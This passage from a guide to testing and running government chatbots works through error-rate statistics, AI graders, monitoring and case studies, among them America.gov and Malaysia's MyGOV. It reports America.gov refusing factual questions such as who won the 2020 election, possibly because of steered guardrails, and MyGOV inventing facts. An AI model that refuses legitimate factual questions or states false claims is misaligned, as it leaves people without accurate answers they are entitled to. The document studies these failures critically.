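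The formula assumes that the markers chose answers at random. In the third trial, departments marked at least a quarter of the questions about their own content, but the government does not explain how they chose which ones to mark. If they favoured answers that looked interesting or suspicious, the true accuracy could lie outside the margin, however many they marked.

A public body may also want to claim that serious errors are rarer than some limit θ. By the same reasoning as for Tlaxcala's invented amounts, n tests without an error support that claim with 95% confidence if (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup> is at most 5%, so

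$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)}$$

| Claim | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

(The calculation for Tlaxcala used a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which raises 299 to 368.)

A good chatbot can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it will answer all 299 questions without an error only 22% of the time. Northshire should decide in advance whether to allow an error and extend the test, because repeating the test until the chatbot passes would prove very little.

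For the heating grant, Northshire's service would need an error rate of no more than 0.125% to do no more harm than its bin service. To confirm that rate, it would have to answer 2,396 grant questions without an error. Marking the answers at five minutes each would take one person about 200 hours. Staff could check a few approved texts and the code that chooses between them much faster.

### What an AI marker can replace

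Because marking is slow, many teams use a language model to grade the answers, a method called LLM-as-judge. In the third Canadian trial, AI marked 174 of the 1,155 answers, and each of those 174 resembled an answer to a similar question. The 30% of answers that the government describes as "expert-evaluated" therefore seems to include some that no expert marked.

Using AI to mark 174 of the answers probably had little effect on the headline figure. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 38 errors in 1,155 answers. If all 38 were among the 981 answers that experts marked, accuracy in that group would be 96.1%. But if the AI had wrongly passed one in ten of its 174 answers, overall accuracy would fall to about 95.2%. The government's account gives no rate of agreement between the AI's marks and the experts'.

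There is a measured rate for a related task, judging whether context is sufficient: in Joren and colleagues' test, the AI's labels matched people's 93% of the time. Suppose an AI marker did equally well on right and wrong answers from a chatbot that is 96.7% accurate:

| 1,000 answers | AI passes | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 967 right | 899 | 68 |
| 33 wrong | 2 | 31 |

The marker would put accuracy at 90.1%, and about two-thirds of the answers it failed would be right. A useless marker that passed everything would agree with the experts more often, 96.7% of the time, and catch no errors at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

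$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is 0 for the marker that passes everything and 0.44 for the one in the table. A supplier that quotes only a percentage of agreement should also state how many of the wrong answers its marker caught.

In principle, Northshire can correct the AI's estimate. If the AI fails a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, and fails a share m of all answers, the true error rate is

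$$e = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

With the figures above, this gives the true error rate of 3.3%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If Northshire believed that f was 6% when it was really 7%, it would estimate an error rate of 4.4%. To estimate f to within one percentage point, experts would have to mark about 2,500 right answers, and with that many marked the council would have little need for the AI to estimate its error rate.

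An AI marker is much more useful for finding errors than for counting them. In the table, experts who read only the 99 answers that the AI marked as wrong would find 31 of the 33 errors with a tenth of the work. They should still read a random sample of the answers it marked as correct. Like a support check, an AI marker can miss outdated facts and omissions unless the reference answer is current and lists every condition.

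### Where public bodies set the bar

The UK released GOV.UK Chat at 90% accuracy. It did not publicise the release at first, so that the Government Digital Service (2026) could see how people used the chatbot in real conditions. Mitoyo, a Japanese city of about 59,000 people, did not release its chatbot to the public, although it had roughly the same score.

Mitoyo's residents sort their rubbish into 18 categories, and many call the city to ask how. On 1 June 2023 the city began a trial of a ChatGPT-based chatbot built by the Matsuo Lab, an AI research group. Sumida City Council's *地域産業都市委員会行政調査報告書* (2023) records what Mitoyo officials told visiting councillors from Tokyo that October. At first the chatbot answered about 60% of questions correctly. The city had forgotten to tell residents not to act on the answers, so staff had to publish corrections, sometimes working until around midnight.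 The city ended the planned six-month trial after five weeks. The lab then used some 3,000 questions from the trial to raise accuracy to about 90%.

The officials wanted close to 100% accuracy. They receive five to ten telephone enquiries a day, so a chatbot that answered these with 90% accuracy would make a mistake every day or two. If someone puts rubbish out on the wrong day, the collectors leave it behind with a yellow card, and staff have to sort out the problem. The officials concluded that the chatbot would create more work than it saved. At 99% accuracy, it would make a mistake every 10 to 20 days. The officials had not given up on a second trial, but thought a full launch would be extremely difficult.

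The officials also saw that some errors do no harm. The chatbot told people to take food trays to a supermarket's recycling box, while the city wanted them put out with the plastics. Either was acceptable in practice, so the officials suggested counting the answer as right. They judged that the chatbot could not match their staff, but reported no test of how often staff gave the right answer by telephone. That figure would strengthen their case for requiring very high accuracy.

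Chofu, a city in western Tokyo, made the task easier for its bulky-waste system. According to a question-and-answer document from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025), the AI could answer only with categories the city had prepared, because the city did not want to leave every judgement to the AI.

Alaska's courts also began with a very high standard of accuracy for their chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which helps people with probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. "We need to be 100% accurate," the courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). During development, AVA suggested that people seeking legal help try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though Alaska has no law school. The project was planned for three months but took more than fifteen.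 The team had hoped AVA would match the help that court staff give, but lowered that goal because some answers were still inaccurate or incomplete. The courts released AVA in January 2026, according to the Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast (2026).

The team first tested AVA with 91 questions, but marking the answers took too long, so they cut the list to 16 (15, according to the podcast's page). The shorter list mixed common questions with complicated ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong. Such a list is a sensible way to check that an update has not brought back old errors, but it cannot establish an accuracy rate. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 17%. With a perfect score on a random sample of 91, the limit would be 3.2%.

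Northshire should set a minimum accuracy for each subject before it sees any results, and pass the chatbot only if the lower end of the margin of error is above that minimum. In its test, 90% of the 200 grant answers were right, with a margin of about four points. That puts the lower end at 86%, just below the 87% minimum based on the council's cost estimates. With the same score on 400 questions, the lower end would be just over 87% and the chatbot would pass.

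### Why published accuracy figures cannot be ranked

In July 2026 Miyoshi, a city in Hiroshima prefecture, tested a telephone service in which an AI voice answered questions about sorting waste. The city reviewed 191 of the 394 calls, and Miyoshi City's *ごみ分別案内 Voice AI 実証実験結果報告書* (2026) gives four success rates for them:

| What counted as success | Calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stated nothing unfounded | 170 of 175 | 97.1% |
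| The AI handled the call acceptably | 128 of 172 | 74.4% |
| The AI gave the right answer | 93 of 130 | 71.5% |
| The AI completed the call without staff | 79 of 191 | 41.4% |

The city was careful to publish more than the first figure. The AI rarely hallucinated, but it often misheard the name of an item or district, or lacked the information to answer. The 71.5% excludes 48 calls where the city had not given the AI the information it needed. Counting those calls as failures would lower the figure to 52%. The 74.4% includes 39 calls where the AI neither answered nor transferred the caller, but handled its failure properly.

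Whether Canada's chatbot looks better than Britain's also depends on the definition of accuracy. GOV.UK Chat's 90% score includes only answers that meet every standard for published content. In its second trial, Canada's AI Answers scored higher than that for answers without an error (95%), but lower for answers that were fully correct and useful (80.5%). Neither measure is quite the same as the British one.

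The questions differ too. In the second Canadian trial, 12% of the questions were about AI Answers itself, while Mitoyo's were all about rubbish. Some teams also adjust the chatbot while testing it. Thomson Reuters reports that one legal-help chatbot reached 99% accuracy through repeated testing and refinement. That figure means much less if the final test reused questions from earlier rounds.

In *Towards Custom AI Benchmarking for the Government of Canada*, Bernier-Colborne, Gauthier and Vajjala (2026) argue that existing benchmarks are generally inadequate for choosing AI systems for the Canadian government, and describe CAN-Bench, a bilingual benchmark they are building. It could give Canadian departments a shared test to help them choose between models, but another country would have to write its own questions and reference answers.

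A council choosing between two suppliers can run its own comparison. Northshire would give both chatbots the same pages and the same 500 questions, and hide from the markers which chatbot wrote each answer. Only the questions that one chatbot gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. If the first chatbot alone is right on 30 questions and the second alone on 15, the council has fairly good evidence that the first is more accurate on its residents' questions, because two equally accurate chatbots would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The council should still check which chatbot makes the more serious mistakes.

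## Keeping sources correct and running the service

Expert markers compare a chatbot's answers with official pages, so a high score means the answers match the pages. The pages may still be wrong. Canada's markers, for example, found outdated instructions on the government's website.

The council is the best possible source for the heating grant's income limit because it sets the limit. Its page can be wrong only if it misstates that decision, and staff can correct it. But people also ask government chatbots whether vaccines cause autism or whether food prices have fallen. The answers depend on evidence, and a public body can't make a false one true by publishing it, but a grounded chatbot treats them the same way as the income limit.

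### America.gov and the limits of official sources

The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The site's chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), it can answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources".

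Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some things right and others wrong, she reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Its health answers cited agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Thirty-seven questions chosen by one doctor can expose errors but can't establish an error rate for health questions in general.

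An official source can become inaccurate. The CDC's website used to say that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote that text and added false information, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025). Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports the same change, and both outlets are strongly critical of Kennedy. A chatbot that accurately summarised the new page would pass a link check, a support check, and any test whose reference answers came from that page.

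Excluding the whole agency would remove good information too. In August 2026, President Trump claimed that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the country did not, and cited CDC materials about protecting children from 14 diseases before age two. This example comes from *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to Trump.

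Answers like that one drew attention to the site on its first day, and then some of them stopped. Reporters' accounts give this sequence:

| When | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| During the launch event | Began to refuse "political questions", including one on the 2020 election |
| That afternoon | Refused the question about grocery prices |
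| That evening | Answered questions of this kind again |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Refused to tell an Axios reporter who won in 2020 |
| Later that day | Told the same reporter that Joe Biden won |

Weissert (2026) reported the refusals during the launch event in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, an Associated Press article. The chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record. Yet on 30 September it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot did not consistently distinguish official facts from political commentary.

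The White House told reporters that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information. In that statement, it neither confirmed nor denied that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about its guardrails.

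David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several harmless explanations. A question may be so borderline that chance determines whether the model treats it as "too political". Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but added that the guardrails might be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

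The headline on Weissert's report attributes the refusals to the White House, and Legum blames the administration without showing how he knows. The published details don't establish whether they're right. Lotz got refusals on three subjects, and an editor who asked the same questions got refusals too. If the chatbot refused at random half the time, six refusals in a row would happen one time in 64. But the editor may have received stored copies of earlier replies, which would leave only three independent refusals, and three in a row would happen one time in eight. Meanwhile, a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won, which doesn't fit a ban that took effect for everyone at once, unless that answer was also a stored copy.

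The stakes will rise when the site handles transactions. Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026), and forms and renewals should follow in 2027.

### An upkeep routine

Northshire's chatbot will mostly need rules that the council sets, which makes upkeep easier. Every page it can search needs an owner and a review date, just as prewritten answers do. If a page has no owner, the software should leave it out of the index. That requirement might well have excluded the neglected gov.uk page that put an old company fee in Google's summary.

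Scheduled reviews are a slow way to catch a changed rule. Suppose ten residents a day ask the chatbot a question that depends on the income limit, and staff review the source page every T days. If the limit changes at a random point between reviews, the old figure stays up for T/2 days on average, and the chatbot gives an average of 5T outdated answers.

| When staff correct the page | Average delay | Outdated answers |
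|---|---|---|
| At a yearly review | 183 days | 1,825 |
| At a quarterly review | 46 days | 456 |
| The day after the rule changes | 1 day | 10 |

The council's decision should therefore trigger the update. When councillors approve a new limit, the officer responsible lists every page and template that quotes the old one, and the task stays open until the owners have changed them all. The software then re-indexes those pages. It must delete the old chunks when it adds the new ones, or the search will find both, and it must clear any stored answers. Finally, staff run the fixed test questions for that scheme.

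Northshire may announce in February that the limit will rise on 1 April. A chatbot that starts using the new page at once would give the April limit to people applying in March. Each stored passage needs a start date and, if it has one, an end date, so the software can select the rule in force when the resident applies.

The council also needs to find pages that contradict each other. With 2,000 pages, a language model that compared every pair would make 1,999,000 comparisons. If staff first sort the pages into 100 subjects of 20 pages each, and the model compares pages only within a subject, it makes 190 comparisons per subject, or 19,000 in all. Ordinary code can check figures better than a model can. Staff or a model can copy each figure into a table with its scheme, condition and dates, and the code can list any condition that has two different values in force on the same day.

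When two pages conflict, the newer one may be wrong, since a news item from June may quote last year's limit. A page owner should decide which is correct, and until then the chatbot should decline to give the figure and refer the resident to staff. Some conflicts come from politics rather than mistakes. When the Associated Press asked America.gov about the Pentagon, it answered that the building is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order in 2025 aimed at renaming the department the Department of War. A template can set the wording for such cases in advance.

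None of this helps if the page's owner introduced the error, as with the CDC's text on autism. If a rewritten page reverses an earlier conclusion, the operator could hold it back until someone outside the owner's team has checked it against the evidence. But that would let the chatbot's managers overrule the department responsible for the subject, which is hard to justify for a benefit rule. For a disputed medical claim, it might be better for the chatbot to decline to answer and refer the person to a doctor. A public archive of old versions would at least let outsiders see what changed and when.

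### A log that can explain an answer

Northshire should be able to reconstruct any answer. The log has to identify the version of the page that the model received, because a link only leads to the live page, which may have changed since.

| What the log records | What staff can find out |
|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | What the resident read |
| The passages used and the version of each page | Which answers relied on a page that was wrong |
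| The model and its version | Whether two models treat a question differently |
| The version of the instructions and guardrails | Whether a change made by staff caused a refusal |
| Whether the answer was a stored copy | Whether someone got an old answer after an update |

The last three rows would have largely explained America.gov's refusals. The second row matters more for benefits. If staff discover on 15 April that the grant page was still showing the old limit between 1 and 14 April, they can search for that version and find the roughly 140 answers that relied on it.

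Such a log will contain details of people's incomes, health and family troubles, so the council should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting entries. That date should fall after the deadline for appealing against a decision, because a resident may need the record to show why they applied late.

### MyGOV's two launches

Malaysia's MyGOV app, which gave access to 34 government services, had an AI chatbot for less than a day in August 2025. The National Digital Department, which made the app, wanted the chatbot to become a national source of reference. The chatbot ran on a Malaysian language model that was still in training, according to SoyaCincau's *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense* (2025).

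When the technology site's reporters asked the chatbot who the communications minister was, it gave the wrong name. It also described the digital ministry's most senior official as a famous Filipino actor and model. More seriously for the public, it gave 1 July 2022 as the start date for both a newly announced RM100 cash payment and a petrol price cut that was due the following month. When the reporters asked for its source, it replied that the matter was not relevant to MyGOV.

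The department disabled the chatbot the same day and replaced it with the words "Coming soon". New York, by contrast, kept MyCity running for nearly two years after reporters exposed its errors. But people who had already asked the department's chatbot about the cash payment could not tell from the new label that the date was wrong.

The chatbot returned in August 2026, and its errors had changed, as Wong (2026), in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, found:

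| Subject | Answer in August 2026 | Correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Passports | Valid for five years only | A ten-year passport had become available |
| BUDI, a fuel assistance programme | Covers only RON95 petrol | It also had a diesel scheme |
| Chief minister of Negeri Sembilan | Aminuddin bin Harun | Ismail Lasim |

Most of the chatbot's errors in 2025 look like inventions, while those in 2026 look like outdated facts. This suggests that the chatbot had come to depend more on stored information, some of which nobody had updated. Wong tested too few questions to show how often the chatbot was wrong, and only its operators could confirm what caused the errors.

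When the chatbot didn't have the fee for renewing a driving licence, it rightly said so and directed the user to the road transport department. With passports and diesel, however, it treated missing information as proof that something did not exist. Northshire's instructions should forbid this, because a person who is told "there is no diesel scheme" may give up help they are entitled to. "I could not find a diesel scheme" is true and prompts them to look further.

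MyGOV did best when it fetched a personal record. With the user's permission, it used their identity card number to look up traffic fines, unclaimed money and their passport's expiry date. The expiry date comes from the passport office's record, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone keeping a web page current. These lookups require secure identification, because a mistake there would show one person's fines to another.

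### Monitoring, corrections and switching off

Once the service is live, Northshire can watch for sudden changes in how often it declines. It receives about 10,000 questions a month, or 333 a day. If it normally declines 12% of them, chance alone should rarely push the daily rate above

$$0.12 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{333}} = 17.3\%$$

If the rate is higher, someone should look for a cause, such as a broken index or a badly worded guardrail. This method doesn't work for homelessness questions, because only about three arrive each day. Staff can read all of those instead.

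The council should also ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions every morning, including easy ones whose answers change, such as the current grant limit and the name of the council leader. Daily checks like this could have caught several of MyGOV's errors before a journalist did.

Experts mark a random sample of 50 grant answers each week to measure accuracy. In the council's test, 10% of grant answers were wrong or incomplete. If that rate continues, a weekly sample will contain 11 or more errors by chance about once every two years (0.9% of weeks). If the true rate jumps to 25%, there is a 74% chance that the first week's sample will contain at least 11 errors, and a 93% chance that at least one of the first two samples will. Eleven errors is therefore a reasonable trigger for switching off grant answers until staff find the fault.

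Some faults should not wait for a weekly count. Northshire could write down beforehand that staff will switch off a subject at once if:

- a confirmed wrong answer could cost someone their home, their health or a deadline they cannot recover;
- the official pages have changed and the index has not;
- the log has stopped recording which sources the answers use.

Switching off one subject keeps the rest of the service running, so the chatbot can still answer questions about bin collection days while its grant answers are unavailable. The manager on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a committee or the supplier. While a subject is off, the chatbot should instead show a link to the official page, the telephone number and the reason for the interruption.

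The council then has to send the correct answer to people who were given the wrong one. Of the 140 residents who were told the old income limit, perhaps 40 had signed in and can receive a message, but the other 100 are anonymous. A notice on the chatbot and the grant page will reach some of them, but a household that believes it earns too much has little reason to come back. Northshire should also accept late claims from that period where its rules allow, without requiring proof that the applicant used the chatbot. Giving every conversation a reference number would make later cases easier to settle.

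Agencies should also monitor how the chatbot hands people over to staff. MyGOV often sent people to another website or an email address, where they had to start again. The officer who takes over should receive the conversation and the passages the search found. Staff should record their answers, because repeated handovers about the same missing rule probably mean that someone needs to write a page about it.

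### Limits and disclosure

A public body can also reduce harm by telling people what its chatbot will not do. Singapore's Chat.Gov.SG, for example, does not assess eligibility. This restriction is useful for a benefits service because the chatbot can still explain the income and savings limits while an official decides the case.

The boundary works only if the chatbot keeps to it. A resident who types "We live on £19,200, can we get the grant?" is asking for an assessment, and a model will readily give one. GOV.UK Chat gave one to the pensioner who asked about her heating payment. Northshire should test its chatbot with 50 questions like this and count how many answers contain an assessment. It should also state the limit beside each eligibility answer, with a link to the application form, because few people will remember a notice from the first screen.

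Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the provider of a chatbot to make sure people are told clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The EU postponed some of the Act's other duties, but not this one. A city that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider, so it cannot leave the duty to its supplier. The Act also classes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, which brings much heavier duties. A council in the EU therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep its chatbot from deciding cases.

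The UK government requires its central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. The technical record for GOV.UK Chat is one of these. Local councils don't have to publish records but can do so voluntarily. Records can go out of date, and the one for GOV.UK Chat predates the chatbot's release in the app by five months.

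Singapore's chatbot information card dates from 2026. Northshire could make its own card giving the date of the last index update, the subjects the chatbot does not cover, the latest error rate for each subject it does cover, and how to reach staff. For a resident deciding whether to trust an answer about eviction, the 12% error rate would be more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

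### Giving the model to staff instead

A council that can't get its model's error rate low enough can restrict the model to staff. They put the citizen's question to it, check the draft against the sources, and give the answer themselves. The French government developed an assistant called Albert for staff at its France Services counters, where people go for help with official paperwork.

Citizens Advice, a British charity that advises people on issues such as debt, benefits and housing, tested a stricter version called Caddy, which it developed with the government's AI incubator. An adviser enters the client's question, Caddy drafts an answer with links to trusted pages, and a supervisor approves or rejects the draft before the adviser uses it. In a trial, advisers with Caddy responded in about half the time, and about 80% of the drafts were ready to use. Some of the other drafts may only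 have needed more detail, and supervisors may have approved some that contained errors.

Checking drafts saves time only if staff don't have to replace too many of them. Suppose Northshire's staff take ten minutes to answer a grant question from scratch and three minutes to check a draft, and they completely rewrite a share u of the drafts. The average time per question is 3 + 10u minutes, which is less than ten as long as u is below 70%. With 900 grant questions a month and one draft in five rewritten, the work takes 75 hours instead of 150. A public chatbot would need staff only to mark samples and take handovers, and it would also answer outside office hours.

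The gain in accuracy depends on how many errors staff notice. If 10% of the drafts are wrong and staff catch 80% of those, 2% of citizens get a wrong answer. If staff grow used to good drafts and catch only half of the errors, 5% do. Staff are more likely to notice a strange claim than a missing savings limit, so the screen should show the scheme's conditions next to the draft and require staff to tick each one.

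Staff also need to know the rules, because people who don't know a rule will struggle to notice when a fluent draft leaves it out. The Canadian tax agency's employees often got general questions wrong. Northshire can measure how well its staff catch errors by giving them 50 drafts in training, ten of which contain a planted error, and counting how many of the ten they find.
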